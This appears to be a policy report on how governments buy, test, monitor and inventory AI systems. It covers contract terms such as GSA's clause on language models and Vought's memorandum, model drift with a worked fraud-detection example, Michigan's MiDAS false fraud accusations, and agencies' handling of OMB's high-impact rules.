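FEMA wanted a generative AI tool to help draft hazard mitigation plans, in which local communities explain how they will reduce the damage from future disasters. Its officials told GAO that they could not meet key deadlines if they awarded a new contract for their specific needs, so they placed an order under an existing one. This limited the terms on AI that they could include, and they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026, and GAO does not give the reason.

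Nothing about this was improper, and since 2025 federal policy has pushed agencies to rely more on contracts that GSA has already negotiated. When GSA negotiated the contract, it may have settled the price and confirmed that the vendor was reliable, but it could hardly have checked whether a particular AI tool would write good disaster plans for small towns.

States and cities do something similar when they adopt a contract that another government has negotiated, which buyers call piggybacking. A weak contract can spread widely this way. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often piggybacked without negotiating additional terms, so the new AI clauses that some of them had written were left out of these purchases.

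State contracts in general seem to contain few terms written for AI. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). They classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages are a crude measure, since one well-written clause on testing can be more useful than ten vague ones. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a government may be bound by poor terms for a long time.

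### Small purchases, free tools and donations

Most governments let staff make small purchases without competitive bidding. In the cities studied by Johnson and colleagues, employees could buy things below a certain price with a government purchasing card. A procurement director said the limit uses price as a proxy for risk. That works reasonably well for office furniture, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do. One city ran a trial of generative AI that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

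In some cities the IT department found out about such purchases only afterwards, if at all. The buyer also accepted the vendor's standard terms, because there was no contract to negotiate. Donations can skip the same steps. Palantir gave its predictive policing technology to New Orleans as a philanthropic gift, according to Johnson and colleagues. At least one large city, however, does send gifts through its central procurement review.

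Staff can also use AI that their employer has not acquired. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, note that in 2023 the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to enter sensitive official data into generative AI tools, when many were already using them to draft policy and letters. They also cite a survey in which more than 80% of workers used AI tools that their employer had not approved. The survey covered workers in general, so the figure for government could be quite different. Procurement rules can do little about this use because there is no purchase to review.

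### How common these routes are

Johnson and colleagues report that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. This is the best evidence available, but it comes from interviews in seven cities, not a count of purchases. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts and conducted the interviews from December 2023 to June 2024. The seven cities were larger than most, and smaller ones may rely even more on free and cheap tools, or may use less AI.

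Even the cities would find it difficult to count the systems that skip review. Where departments can buy cheap software without telling anyone, there is no central list. GAO's 13 federal cases can't show how common the practice is either, because the auditors chose them partly to include different ways of buying. They do show that large federal agencies use some of the same shortcuts as cities.

The number of purchases is also a poor guide to how much harm they could do. A hundred free transcription accounts might matter less than one system that ranks benefit claims, and an expensive system of that kind is more likely to go through a full competition. A count of the systems that affect people's rights and were acquired without a full competition would be more useful, but neither study includes one.

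### The case for buying quickly

People who avoid the full process often have a good reason. Senior VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. At that pace, they said, agencies are no longer buying innovation. GAO cites an estimate by Stanford researchers that the computing power used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months. That is an almost 28-fold increase over two years, so a requirement written at the start could describe a product that nobody would want by the time the contract is awarded.

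Delay also affects the public. The VA wants AI to speed up decisions on veterans' benefits, and if the tool works, every month spent on paperwork makes veterans wait longer than they need to. The White House (2025) made the same case when it announced its new rules for buying AI. Greg Barbaccia, of the office of the federal chief information officer, said agencies had fallen behind largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

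This argument is strongest for chatbots and other products built on the newest general models, and weaker for a tool like OxRec, which used a formula with about a dozen weights. Two more months of checking would not have made that formula noticeably more out of date, and might have spared the probation service years of wrong estimates.

Fast-moving technology is also a reason to avoid long commitments. A GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista just before the next Google appears. An agency that buys quickly could still make that mistake if it signs a contract for many years.

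Testing does not appear to cause most of the delay. The VA's leaders blamed market research requirements and contract approval. An agency could shorten both and still spend a few weeks running the product on old cases. Skipping the checks also causes problems. Maven's staff could not hold vendors accountable, and FEMA's staff could not require more testing.

Three of the cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues separated the review of AI from the purchase. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a support ticket, and trained IT staff assess the risks, whatever the tool costs. Employees reach the right specialists sooner, and the review can cover free tools that the procurement department would never see. The review still depends on employees reporting what they want to use. One city reduced that problem by building the review into the online system that already handled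 its purchases, but most of the others had no such central system.

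## What changes after the contract is signed

A test before signing shows an agency how one version of a product handled one set of cases. A year or two later, the deployed system may be quite different because the vendor has replaced the model, the cases have changed, or staff use the results in a new way. Whether the agency can detect these changes and respond to them depends largely on the contract.

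### How a deployed system departs from the one reviewed

Products built on large language models need a new model fairly often, because the companies that make these models retire old versions. Zava's blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. An agency whose chatbot ran on that model had at most 61 days to find out whether the replacement could do the same work. If the agency had bought the chatbot from a vendor, the vendor could not have moved the date.

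The cases a system handles can also change while its software stays the same, which is a common cause of model drift. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a hypothetical department that uses AI to send incoming letters to the right team. A policy change brings in many letters of a kind that used to be rare, and the system sends them to the wrong team.

Sometimes the agency itself extends the tool's use. The hypothetical agency that ranks benefit claims by fraud risk might start with sickness benefits and then run housing claims through the same tool, since it has already paid for it. Nobody has tested the tool on housing claims, and the people who make them may be quite different from those who claim sickness benefits.

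Finally, how staff treat the results can change. Investigators who have used the ranking for a year may stop reading the files of low-ranked claimants. Or they may stop taking the ranking seriously if most high-ranked claimants turn out to be honest.

A vendor can warn an agency about updates to its tool, but it may know nothing about the other changes. The agency has to keep its own records and compare them over time to find those. For example, if the software logs both the tool's recommendation and the official's decision, the agency can see whether officials overrule the tool less often each year.

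### A worked example of drift

Drift can make a tool much less useful even if the model is as good as ever. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the fraud tool flags 180 of those along with 980 honest claims. It flags 90% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90% of honest ones (its specificity), but only about 16% of the claims it flags are fraudulent (its precision).

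Then the government introduces an identity check that deters half of the fraudsters, so only 100 of the next 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The tool still flags 90% of those, which is 90 claims, and 10% of the 9,900 honest claims, which is 990:

precision = 90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

The general formula, where p is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

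Investigators used to clear between five and six honest people for every fraud they found, and now they clear 11. But the tool flags 1,080 claims, almost as many as before, so a manager who only counts flags would hardly notice the change. Repeating the vendor's original test would not reveal it either, because sensitivity and specificity are both still 90%.

The agency can see a fall in precision in its investigators' results, but a fall in sensitivity is harder to spot. If fraudsters learn to avoid the patterns the model picks up, the tool misses more of them, and investigators rarely look at claims it did not flag. To detect the change, the agency would have to check a random sample of those claims as well. With 200 frauds and a sensitivity of 90%, a sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would contain about two frauds. If sensitivity fell to 60%, it would contain about nine. An agency short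 of investigators may skip this check because it takes so much work to find a few frauds.

Chakraborty suggests recording a baseline when a system goes live, so that drift is easier to notice. In the first weeks, the department would record what kinds of cases arrive and how well the system handles them, and would decide how large a change should trigger an alert. Chakraborty compared four frameworks that UK departments use and found that three have little on this step. The proposal is a concept paper and still needs a trial, but a baseline for the claims tool would take very little work. The agency would mainly need to record how many claims the tool flags and how many of those turn out to be fraudulent.

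### Contract terms for testing and monitoring

Vought's buying memorandum contains the US federal government's main list of contract terms. Where the terms apply, contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. In independent tests, the agency must use data that it has chosen, that closely resemble real cases, and that the vendor should not be able to access. A vendor that has seen the test cases could tune its model to them, perhaps unintentionally, and the system would then perform better in the tests than in everyday use.

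The vendor has to give the agency enough access and time to run these tests. The agency may instead let the vendor run them, as long as the agency watches closely and, if practicable, gets results detailed enough for somebody else to reproduce. The contract must also describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and it can't forbid the agency from sharing the results internally, though it could still prevent the agency from publishing them.

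The memorandum is weaker on updates. Vought only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet a performance standard before the vendor releases it, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies need only consider requiring advance notice of new features. A contract could therefore meet every firm requirement and still let the vendor replace the model without telling anyone.

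Exit terms also matter for review, because an agency that can't leave a vendor can do little about bad test results. Vought requires terms that make it easier to switch vendors, such as data and models that the agency can move elsewhere, help from the old vendor in passing on its knowledge, and rights to code written under the contract. The memorandum also advises agencies to decide, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system, such as a rise in cost or a fall in performance. The claims agency could decide at the start, before anyone had a reason to defend the tool, to reconsider it if its precision fell below 10%.

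### GSA's clause on language models

GSA's contract clause on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will, it requires the vendor to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens the model's safeguards, or makes its output less accurate or truthful. The notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and what harm the vendor found.

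As Zava notes, the seven days begin when the vendor identifies the change, so the rule does not provide advance warning. A faulty update could be in use for months before the vendor notices the fault. The rule may work worst with careless vendors, since a vendor that rarely tests its updates will rarely identify a problem.

The clause does provide for advance testing when a whole model is replaced. The vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that time, the agency can run the same cases through both models and compare the answers. If another company is retiring the model, the vendor must tell the agency within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement as soon as it can. But "reasonable efforts" do not guarantee an overlap, and an agency without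 test cases could spend most of the 30 days writing them.

The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its employees use it, and requires the vendor to make best efforts to provide the tools. These tests matter because a model may do well in the vendor's demonstration but badly once someone has connected it to the agency's documents and added instructions.

Agencies can also get a summary of how the system produced an answer, including the intermediate steps, the model that handled the request and the sources it retrieved. The vendor only has to provide what the system records, and GSA acknowledges in the clause that the summary does not faithfully explain the model's internal reasoning. Still, an agency could use it to check, for instance, whether a chatbot that gave a wrong answer about benefits had retrieved an out-of-date rule.

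The government may suspend use of the model at any time. GSA's June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problems to the government's satisfaction. This right is most useful to an agency that has another way to do the work. A suspension clause would not have made it easier for the Dutch probation service to do without OxRec.

When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and anything it made from that data, such as a version of the model that it trained further for the agency. It must also document the deletion. Deleting the data protects claimants' privacy but could destroy records that a claimant or an auditor later needs. The agency can give different instructions in writing, and it should probably copy those records before the vendor deletes them.

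### What vendors and civil liberties groups objected to

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and covered contracts for any kind of AI capability. It made the main contractor responsible for every AI provider in its supply chain, including those that were not its subcontractors, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower draft in June, which received more than 75 comments.

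Many companies complained that they would be responsible for things they could not control, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells data platforms that can run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider to account for a model that somebody else made. Under the draft, duties would also pass to the publishers of models that anyone can download, even if a publisher never handles government data or deals with the government. The chip maker Nvidia warned that this would shut such models out of federal contracts.

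Both complaints are reasonable, but if neither the seller nor the maker is responsible, the agency may have nobody to ask when a model gets worse. GSA responded by attaching the duties to the data. The final clause extends them to subcontractors that handle government data and requires the main contractor to use best efforts to vet those subcontractors. Contractors must also pass down rules on foreign control, but GSA exempted fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the model itself, from those rules.

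Vendors won other concessions. The June draft protected trade secrets and gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could end a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also softened the duty to provide access to a new model, and the law firm PilieroMazza considered the revised duty far less burdensome than the March version. GSA's final clause capped what a vendor might owe for shutting down a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value.

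Civil liberties groups were more concerned about what the government would test for. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the drafts put those principles into the contract. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups objected in a joint letter. GSA then removed the list of principles and most mentions of the term, as Will reported in *'Hallelujah'* (2026). It also dropped a ban on building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model. Vendors must now make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and they must acknowledge uncertainty.

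The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause much less open to political misuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. This seems right, since the clause would let an agency suspend a chatbot either for inventing tax rules or because an official disliked its answer about an election. Agencies could reduce this risk by publishing what they test for and what counts as failing.

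GSA also narrowed the clause from AI in general to language models. That made the rules easier to write, since some of them make little sense for other software. But the claims tool probably falls outside the clause, because an ordinary statistical model can produce its ranking. So would OxRec if a US agency bought it. Buyers of such tools have to rely on the terms in Vought's memorandum, which do not require notice of updates.

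### Contracts signed before the new rules

Vought's memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. It covers those from earlier solicitations only when the agency renews or extends them. Suppose the claims agency asked for offers in August 2025 and signed a three-year contract in January 2026, with an option to extend. Although it signed after 30 September, the memorandum's terms would not apply until it used the option in January 2029. By then the vendor might have replaced the model several times.

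The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems. It also does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, such as a chatbot that a consultant uses to draft a report, although agencies are supposed to consider asking vendors to disclose such use.

According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), GSA's March draft could have been added to both new and existing contracts under its Multiple Award Schedule, a programme of contracts that other agencies can order from. The final policy leaves the decision on existing contracts to the contracting officer, who might hesitate to reopen a contract that seems to be working, especially if the vendor asks for more money in return. But if the contract gives the agency no right to test the product, the officer has little way of knowing whether it works.

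GSA planned to include the clause in a November 2026 update of the Schedule, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That should help with new purchases because many agencies order through the Schedule.

States write their own contracts. In a collection of more than 600 AI contracts, Kim and Kesari found an average term of seven years. A state that forgot to ask for testing rights could wait that long for its next good chance to get them.

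### Michigan's unemployment system

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired Fast Enterprises to design and run the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was used partly to detect fraud. According to Kim and Kesari, MiDAS wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud from 2013 to 2015, though they also give a total of 40,000. They put the price of the contract at $47 million in one place and $52 million in another. A class action over the accusations ended in a $20 million settlement.

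Kim and Kesari report a false-positive rate of 93% for MiDAS. This almost certainly means that 93% of its accusations were wrong, a precision of about 7%. In the strict sense, the rate would mean that MiDAS accused 93% of all honest claimants, which is hard to believe. The imaginary claims tool's precision was hardly better after fraud had halved, at 8%. That tool does less damage because its agency uses a flag only to decide whose claim to check, whereas people in Michigan who had done nothing wrong faced an accusation of fraud.

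The contract had no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits of performance. Kim and Kesari argue that such terms could have exposed the error rate before it harmed so many people, and they are probably right. But the agency did not need the vendor's code to discover a problem this large. In a random sample of 100 accusations, about 93 would have been wrong, so a few caseworkers with access to the files could have found the problem in the system's first months. An audit clause would have helped mainly by making somebody responsible for checking by a set date. To find subtler faults, such as the wrong weight for drug use in OxRec, a reviewer does need to see the formula or the code.

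In 2022 Michigan replaced MiDAS with a system developed by the consulting firm Deloitte, at a projected cost of about $78 million over ten years. By then the state knew what could go wrong, but the new contract again had no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or audits. The new system may not make the same mistakes, but the state can't rely on the contract to find out whether it does.

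Access to a vendor's formula can also matter to the people whose benefits depend on it. Arkansas could not explain the details of the model it used to determine Medicaid benefits, and an Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because it considered the formula a vendor's trade secret. Kim and Kesari cite both as examples of how a government can lose control of its own decisions.

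### Correcting a model from the outside

An agency may discover that a vendor's model treats some groups unfairly but have no right to change the model. It can still adjust the model's scores. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for early warning systems, which colleges use to identify students who may drop out. Advisers then contact the flagged students.

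The researchers obtained student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, which used a commercial platform to build its prediction models. The platform chose the algorithms, and the college's staff could not change them. The researchers could not experiment on the real system, so they built a replica with the same general type of model. Using the records of 168,550 first-semester students, they trained the replica on half and kept a quarter for the final test. They then tried six published methods of making the replica's predictions fairer without changing the model itself. Some methods moved the score below which the college flags a student, while others reversed individual predictions that were borderline or looked biased.

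The six methods moved errors from one group of students to another, but did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when results look fairer on a college's dashboard but the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

One of the methods, for example, sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the system predicts success for half of the students in every group. Suppose 80 out of 100 students in one group would finish their course, and 30 out of 100 in another would. The system predicts that 50 in each group will finish, so the dashboard shows perfect equality. But the system has flagged at least 30 students in the first group who did not need help, and missed at least 20 in the second group who did.

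Some of these failures had causes other than the locked model. The two methods that favoured advantaged groups did so because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. A college could choose a better definition without asking the vendor, if it noticed the problem. Everyone also faces a mathematical limit: when groups differ in how often they succeed, a model can't in general give reliable probabilities, make errors at equal rates in every group and predict success equally often for every group at the same time. McConvey and colleagues did not test what a college could achieve with full access to the model, so the effect of the restriction is unknown. They also studied only one college, and they do not expect the replica's exact error rates to apply elsewhere.

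The restriction does prevent a buyer from changing which facts about a student the model uses, which past students it learns from, or what it predicts. The model in this study learned to predict whether students would complete their programme in the permitted time, so students who transferred to another institution counted as unsuccessful, just like those who failed. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't separate the two groups. That would require retraining the model with a different definition of success, and a college that wants the right to demand retraining has to put it in the contract.

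## Inventories and risk rules for systems already running

A government can strengthen safeguards before a weak contract comes up for renewal by issuing rules to its own agencies. These rules apply to every system an agency runs, whatever the vendor agreed to. They usually require agencies to list their systems, identify which ones could seriously harm people, add safeguards to those by a set date, and switch off any that still fall short. Mistakes in the first two steps matter most, because a system that is left off the list or wrongly classed as low-risk won't get the safeguards.

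The US federal government tried this in April 2025, when OMB's main memorandum on AI use (M-25-21) gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses up to a minimum standard or stop using them. Agencies could keep running the systems in the meantime, as Biometric Update noted in *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum standard.

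### Making the list

An executive order in 2020 first required agencies to publish AI inventories, and many of the early lists were poor. In 2023 GAO checked the inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. In 2024 GAO found the same mistake at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had not been checking its entries. One of its two cybersecurity entries was not AI.

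The SBA published no inventory until March 2026. Its officials told GAO they could not work out why, because the staff responsible had changed and left little documentation.

Even a careful inventory soon goes out of date. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but in August its Chief AI Officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that it had 139 approved uses (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). The FBI may have approved many of them after January, so the difference does not prove that it hid anything. It plans to disclose the new uses only in its next annual inventory. OMB encourages agencies to update their lists more often but does not require it.

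According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, most inventory entries describe a tool in a single sentence, which is rarely enough to judge how much the tool affects people.

### Deciding what is high-impact

A use of AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that affects rights or safety. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening applicants for federal jobs and detecting fraud in government services. The hypothetical tool that ranks benefit claims is therefore presumed to be high-impact. If the agency thinks the tool does not meet the definition, an official has to explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer. The agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons, and OMB can ask for the full version.

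The presumption is weaker than it looks, because OMB applies it only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether the AI does so is usually what's in dispute. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be really hard to tell. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

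Whether the claims tool's ranking counts as the basis for a decision depends on which decision the agency has in mind. An investigator who has read the whole file can fairly say that its evidence was the basis for deciding whether to stop somebody's payments, but the ranking is almost the only basis for deciding whom to investigate. An agency that wants less paperwork will probably describe the decision about payments.

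### The minimum practices

A high-impact use has to meet seven requirements. The agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks;
2. complete an impact assessment before deployment, covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with an independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk;
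3. monitor the system for harmful effects and for changes in the software, the data or the way staff use it;
4. train the people who use the output, and repeat the training periodically;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe, such as software that can't freeze a payment until an investigator confirms it;
6. give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
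7. let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

These are similar to the Biden administration's rules, but Langevin found some differences. The current memorandum no longer requires a public notice in plain language or a way for people to opt out of AI decisions that affect their rights.

If an agency has already used a system for three years, it can only run the pre-deployment test late. In one respect a late test is better, because the agency can compare the system's predictions with what happened. But by then any errors have already harmed people, and the official who signs the risk acceptance is under pressure to approve something that staff use every day.

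Some agencies also used the one-year grace period for new systems. In January 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, started using a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. The tool's testing, impact assessment and independent review were unfinished at the time, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE had also been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, since May 2025, a month after OMB issued the memorandum. Eight months later, ICE had not completed an impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process.

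### Pilots and waivers

Agencies can avoid the minimum practices in two ways without changing the label. One is to run the system as a pilot. OMB allows this if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer has certified it, and people can opt in or out when possible. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The other is a waiver. The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system after writing a risk assessment that concludes that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The Chief AI Officer can't delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary.

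Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a search of the inventories around the deadline found one waiver, at the Department of Energy. It excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, which was not required because the department had rated the tool not high-impact. Some agencies may not have needed waivers. But a waiver also requires an agency to admit that a risky system lacks a safeguard and to defend that every year, and the agency has less to explain if it lowers the system's label or calls the system a pilot instead.

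### What agencies had done by April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The VA had by far the most work to do, with 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It filled in all nine compliance fields in its inventory for each one. It also moved four other uses out of scope by retiring them or returning them to the pre-deployment stage. OMB wanted agencies to stop using systems that did not meet the standard, so these four changes could be a success, but FedScoop does not give the reasons for them.

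Other agencies had only a few high-impact uses and still did not finish. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as in development. The State Department retired one use and gave no information about appeals for the other two. The Department of Labor reported one high-impact use, which removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or discontinued everything that did not comply.

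The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for a records management system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements.

GSA published an inventory without risk levels. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. DHS had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse, because everyone had known the date for a year. Agencies had longer than that to prepare, because the Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024.

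A Brookings analysis of the 2025 inventories counted 445 high-impact uses across the government. More than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Most agencies compiled their inventories months before the deadline, so the 85% figure mostly shows how much work they still had to do at the start of 2026.

### DHS and Justice after the deadline

DHS posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. The update generally filled in the missing information about safeguards, but it also made several other changes, described in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

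ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage, though it had been in operation since September 2025. It also deleted the entries about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection lowered the label of an app that travellers use to confirm their identity, without giving a reason, and erased information it had already provided about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the app's entry perhaps the most troubling.

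Some of the changes were improvements. DHS raised one use, a search tool for airport screening staff, to high-impact, although it considered an appeal process "not applicable". ICE disclosed that it had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025; the January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed. ICE also retired its résumé scorer and the Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019 to rate people with open immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The deadline may have led ICE to drop these tools, but DHS did not explain the decisions.

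The Justice Department still had no updated inventory in August, according to FedScoop. In January the FBI had not completed the requirements for any of its nine deployed high-impact uses. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that other parts of the department were in a similar position and that the department had withheld some information. According to FedScoop, the department's high-impact uses include PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as OxRec did in the Netherlands. The FBI says a review board tests each of its uses, so the work may be further along than the public record shows.

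The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline. OMB can ask for reports and hold accountability reviews, but the agency has to switch off its own system. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened between April and July to the DHS tools that had no recorded safeguards. DHS should have stopped using any that did not meet the standard.

A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. It lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman objected that a waiver requires no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or end date.

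The waiver has to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when DHS waives one of the seven minimum practices. But OMB's reporting requirements do not cover the surveillance ban, because it is the department's own rule. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expected that a competent official could justify almost any waiver. Neither critic pointed to one that DHS had granted under the new directive, but the department's record on disclosure gives them some reason for concern. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards.

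### The Dutch survey of 2024

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, an outside body, asked 70 government organisations about their AI and found 433 systems that they were using or had used. Only about 22 of these (5%) were in the public Algorithm Register. Of the 433, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, which leaves about 125 working systems. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those, roughly 100 were missing from the register.

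The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because they had never set goals for it.

The organisations rated most of their systems as minimal risk. Many of those ratings are probably right, since about two thirds of the systems mainly help with internal work, such as turning speech into text. But the Court of Audit concluded that the organisations have an incentive to choose a low rating. A low rating could let them avoid the extra conditions that EU law was about to impose on high-risk systems.

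The survey is two years old and relied on what the organisations reported, so it may also have missed systems. It was still much more complete than the register. Readers of the US inventories can't make the same comparison unless someone outside the agencies also counts the systems.

### When the agency chooses the label

US agencies have the same incentive. The agency that runs a system also decides whether to label it high-impact, and without that label the system doesn't require an impact assessment, independent review or appeal process. The 2025 inventories list 110 uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. DHS alone had 46 in January, almost as many as the 51 it rated high-impact. Its usual reason was that the AI only supported a decision.

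The share of uses rated high-impact also varies widely between agencies. It was 59% at the VA, 36% at Justice and 23% at DHS, but under 1% at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which rated two of nearly 450 uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. HHS does different work from the VA, which runs hospitals, so a lower share is not surprising, but one this low is harder to explain because OMB's definition of high-impact includes effects on human health and safety.

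Agencies can reasonably reply that they used to apply the label too widely. The label is most useful when it is selective, because reviewers have limited time, and reviewing harmless office tools leaves less of it for something like Mobile Fortify. Energy's two Copilot products are a plausible example, since they are general-purpose assistants and most of what staff do with them probably affects nobody's rights. The agencies that listed ordinary software as AI made a similar mistake.

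Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Only eight uses gained one, although far more started without a label. People affected by a downgraded use lose the same safeguards whatever the reason. The downgrades don't prove evasion, because many may result from a change in the test. According to Brookings, the 2024 rules covered uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the 2025 rules cover only those that are the principal basis for one. Agencies gave this change as the reason for more than half of the downgrades.

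The totals don't show which downgrades were justified, because that depends on what each tool does, and the public record often has too little detail to tell. In 2024 HHS had a tool to help staff with a backlog of forms about the safety of children it had released from its care. The tool would recommend which forms to deal with first, and HHS rated it safety-impacting. A similar entry in the 2025 inventory describes only extracting facts from the forms and checking that they are complete, and HHS decided that this use was not high-impact. The lower label is reasonable if HHS removed the recommendations, since staff would then choose which child's case to look at first, but it is wrong if HHS only rewrote the description. FedScoop could not find out which had happened because HHS did not answer its questions.

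A list of 110 decisions is short enough for an outside auditor to read every written justification, ask staff how they use the tools, and publish any justifications that are unsound. Agencies would then have a reason to label carefully, and those that had corrected a real mistake would have little to fear.

### When nobody has time to review

Agencies often justify a lower risk label by pointing to a person who reviews the AI's output. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that most uses of AI to evaluate job applicants are not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM's chief information officer said "overly cautious" agencies had been applying the high-impact rules to any use of AI in hiring.

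OPM reasoned that the AI is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data behind its output and evaluates the logic before adopting the result. In OPM's view, the official's own review has to justify the decision, and human oversight alone is not enough. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer guidance but worried that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without any of the required safeguards.

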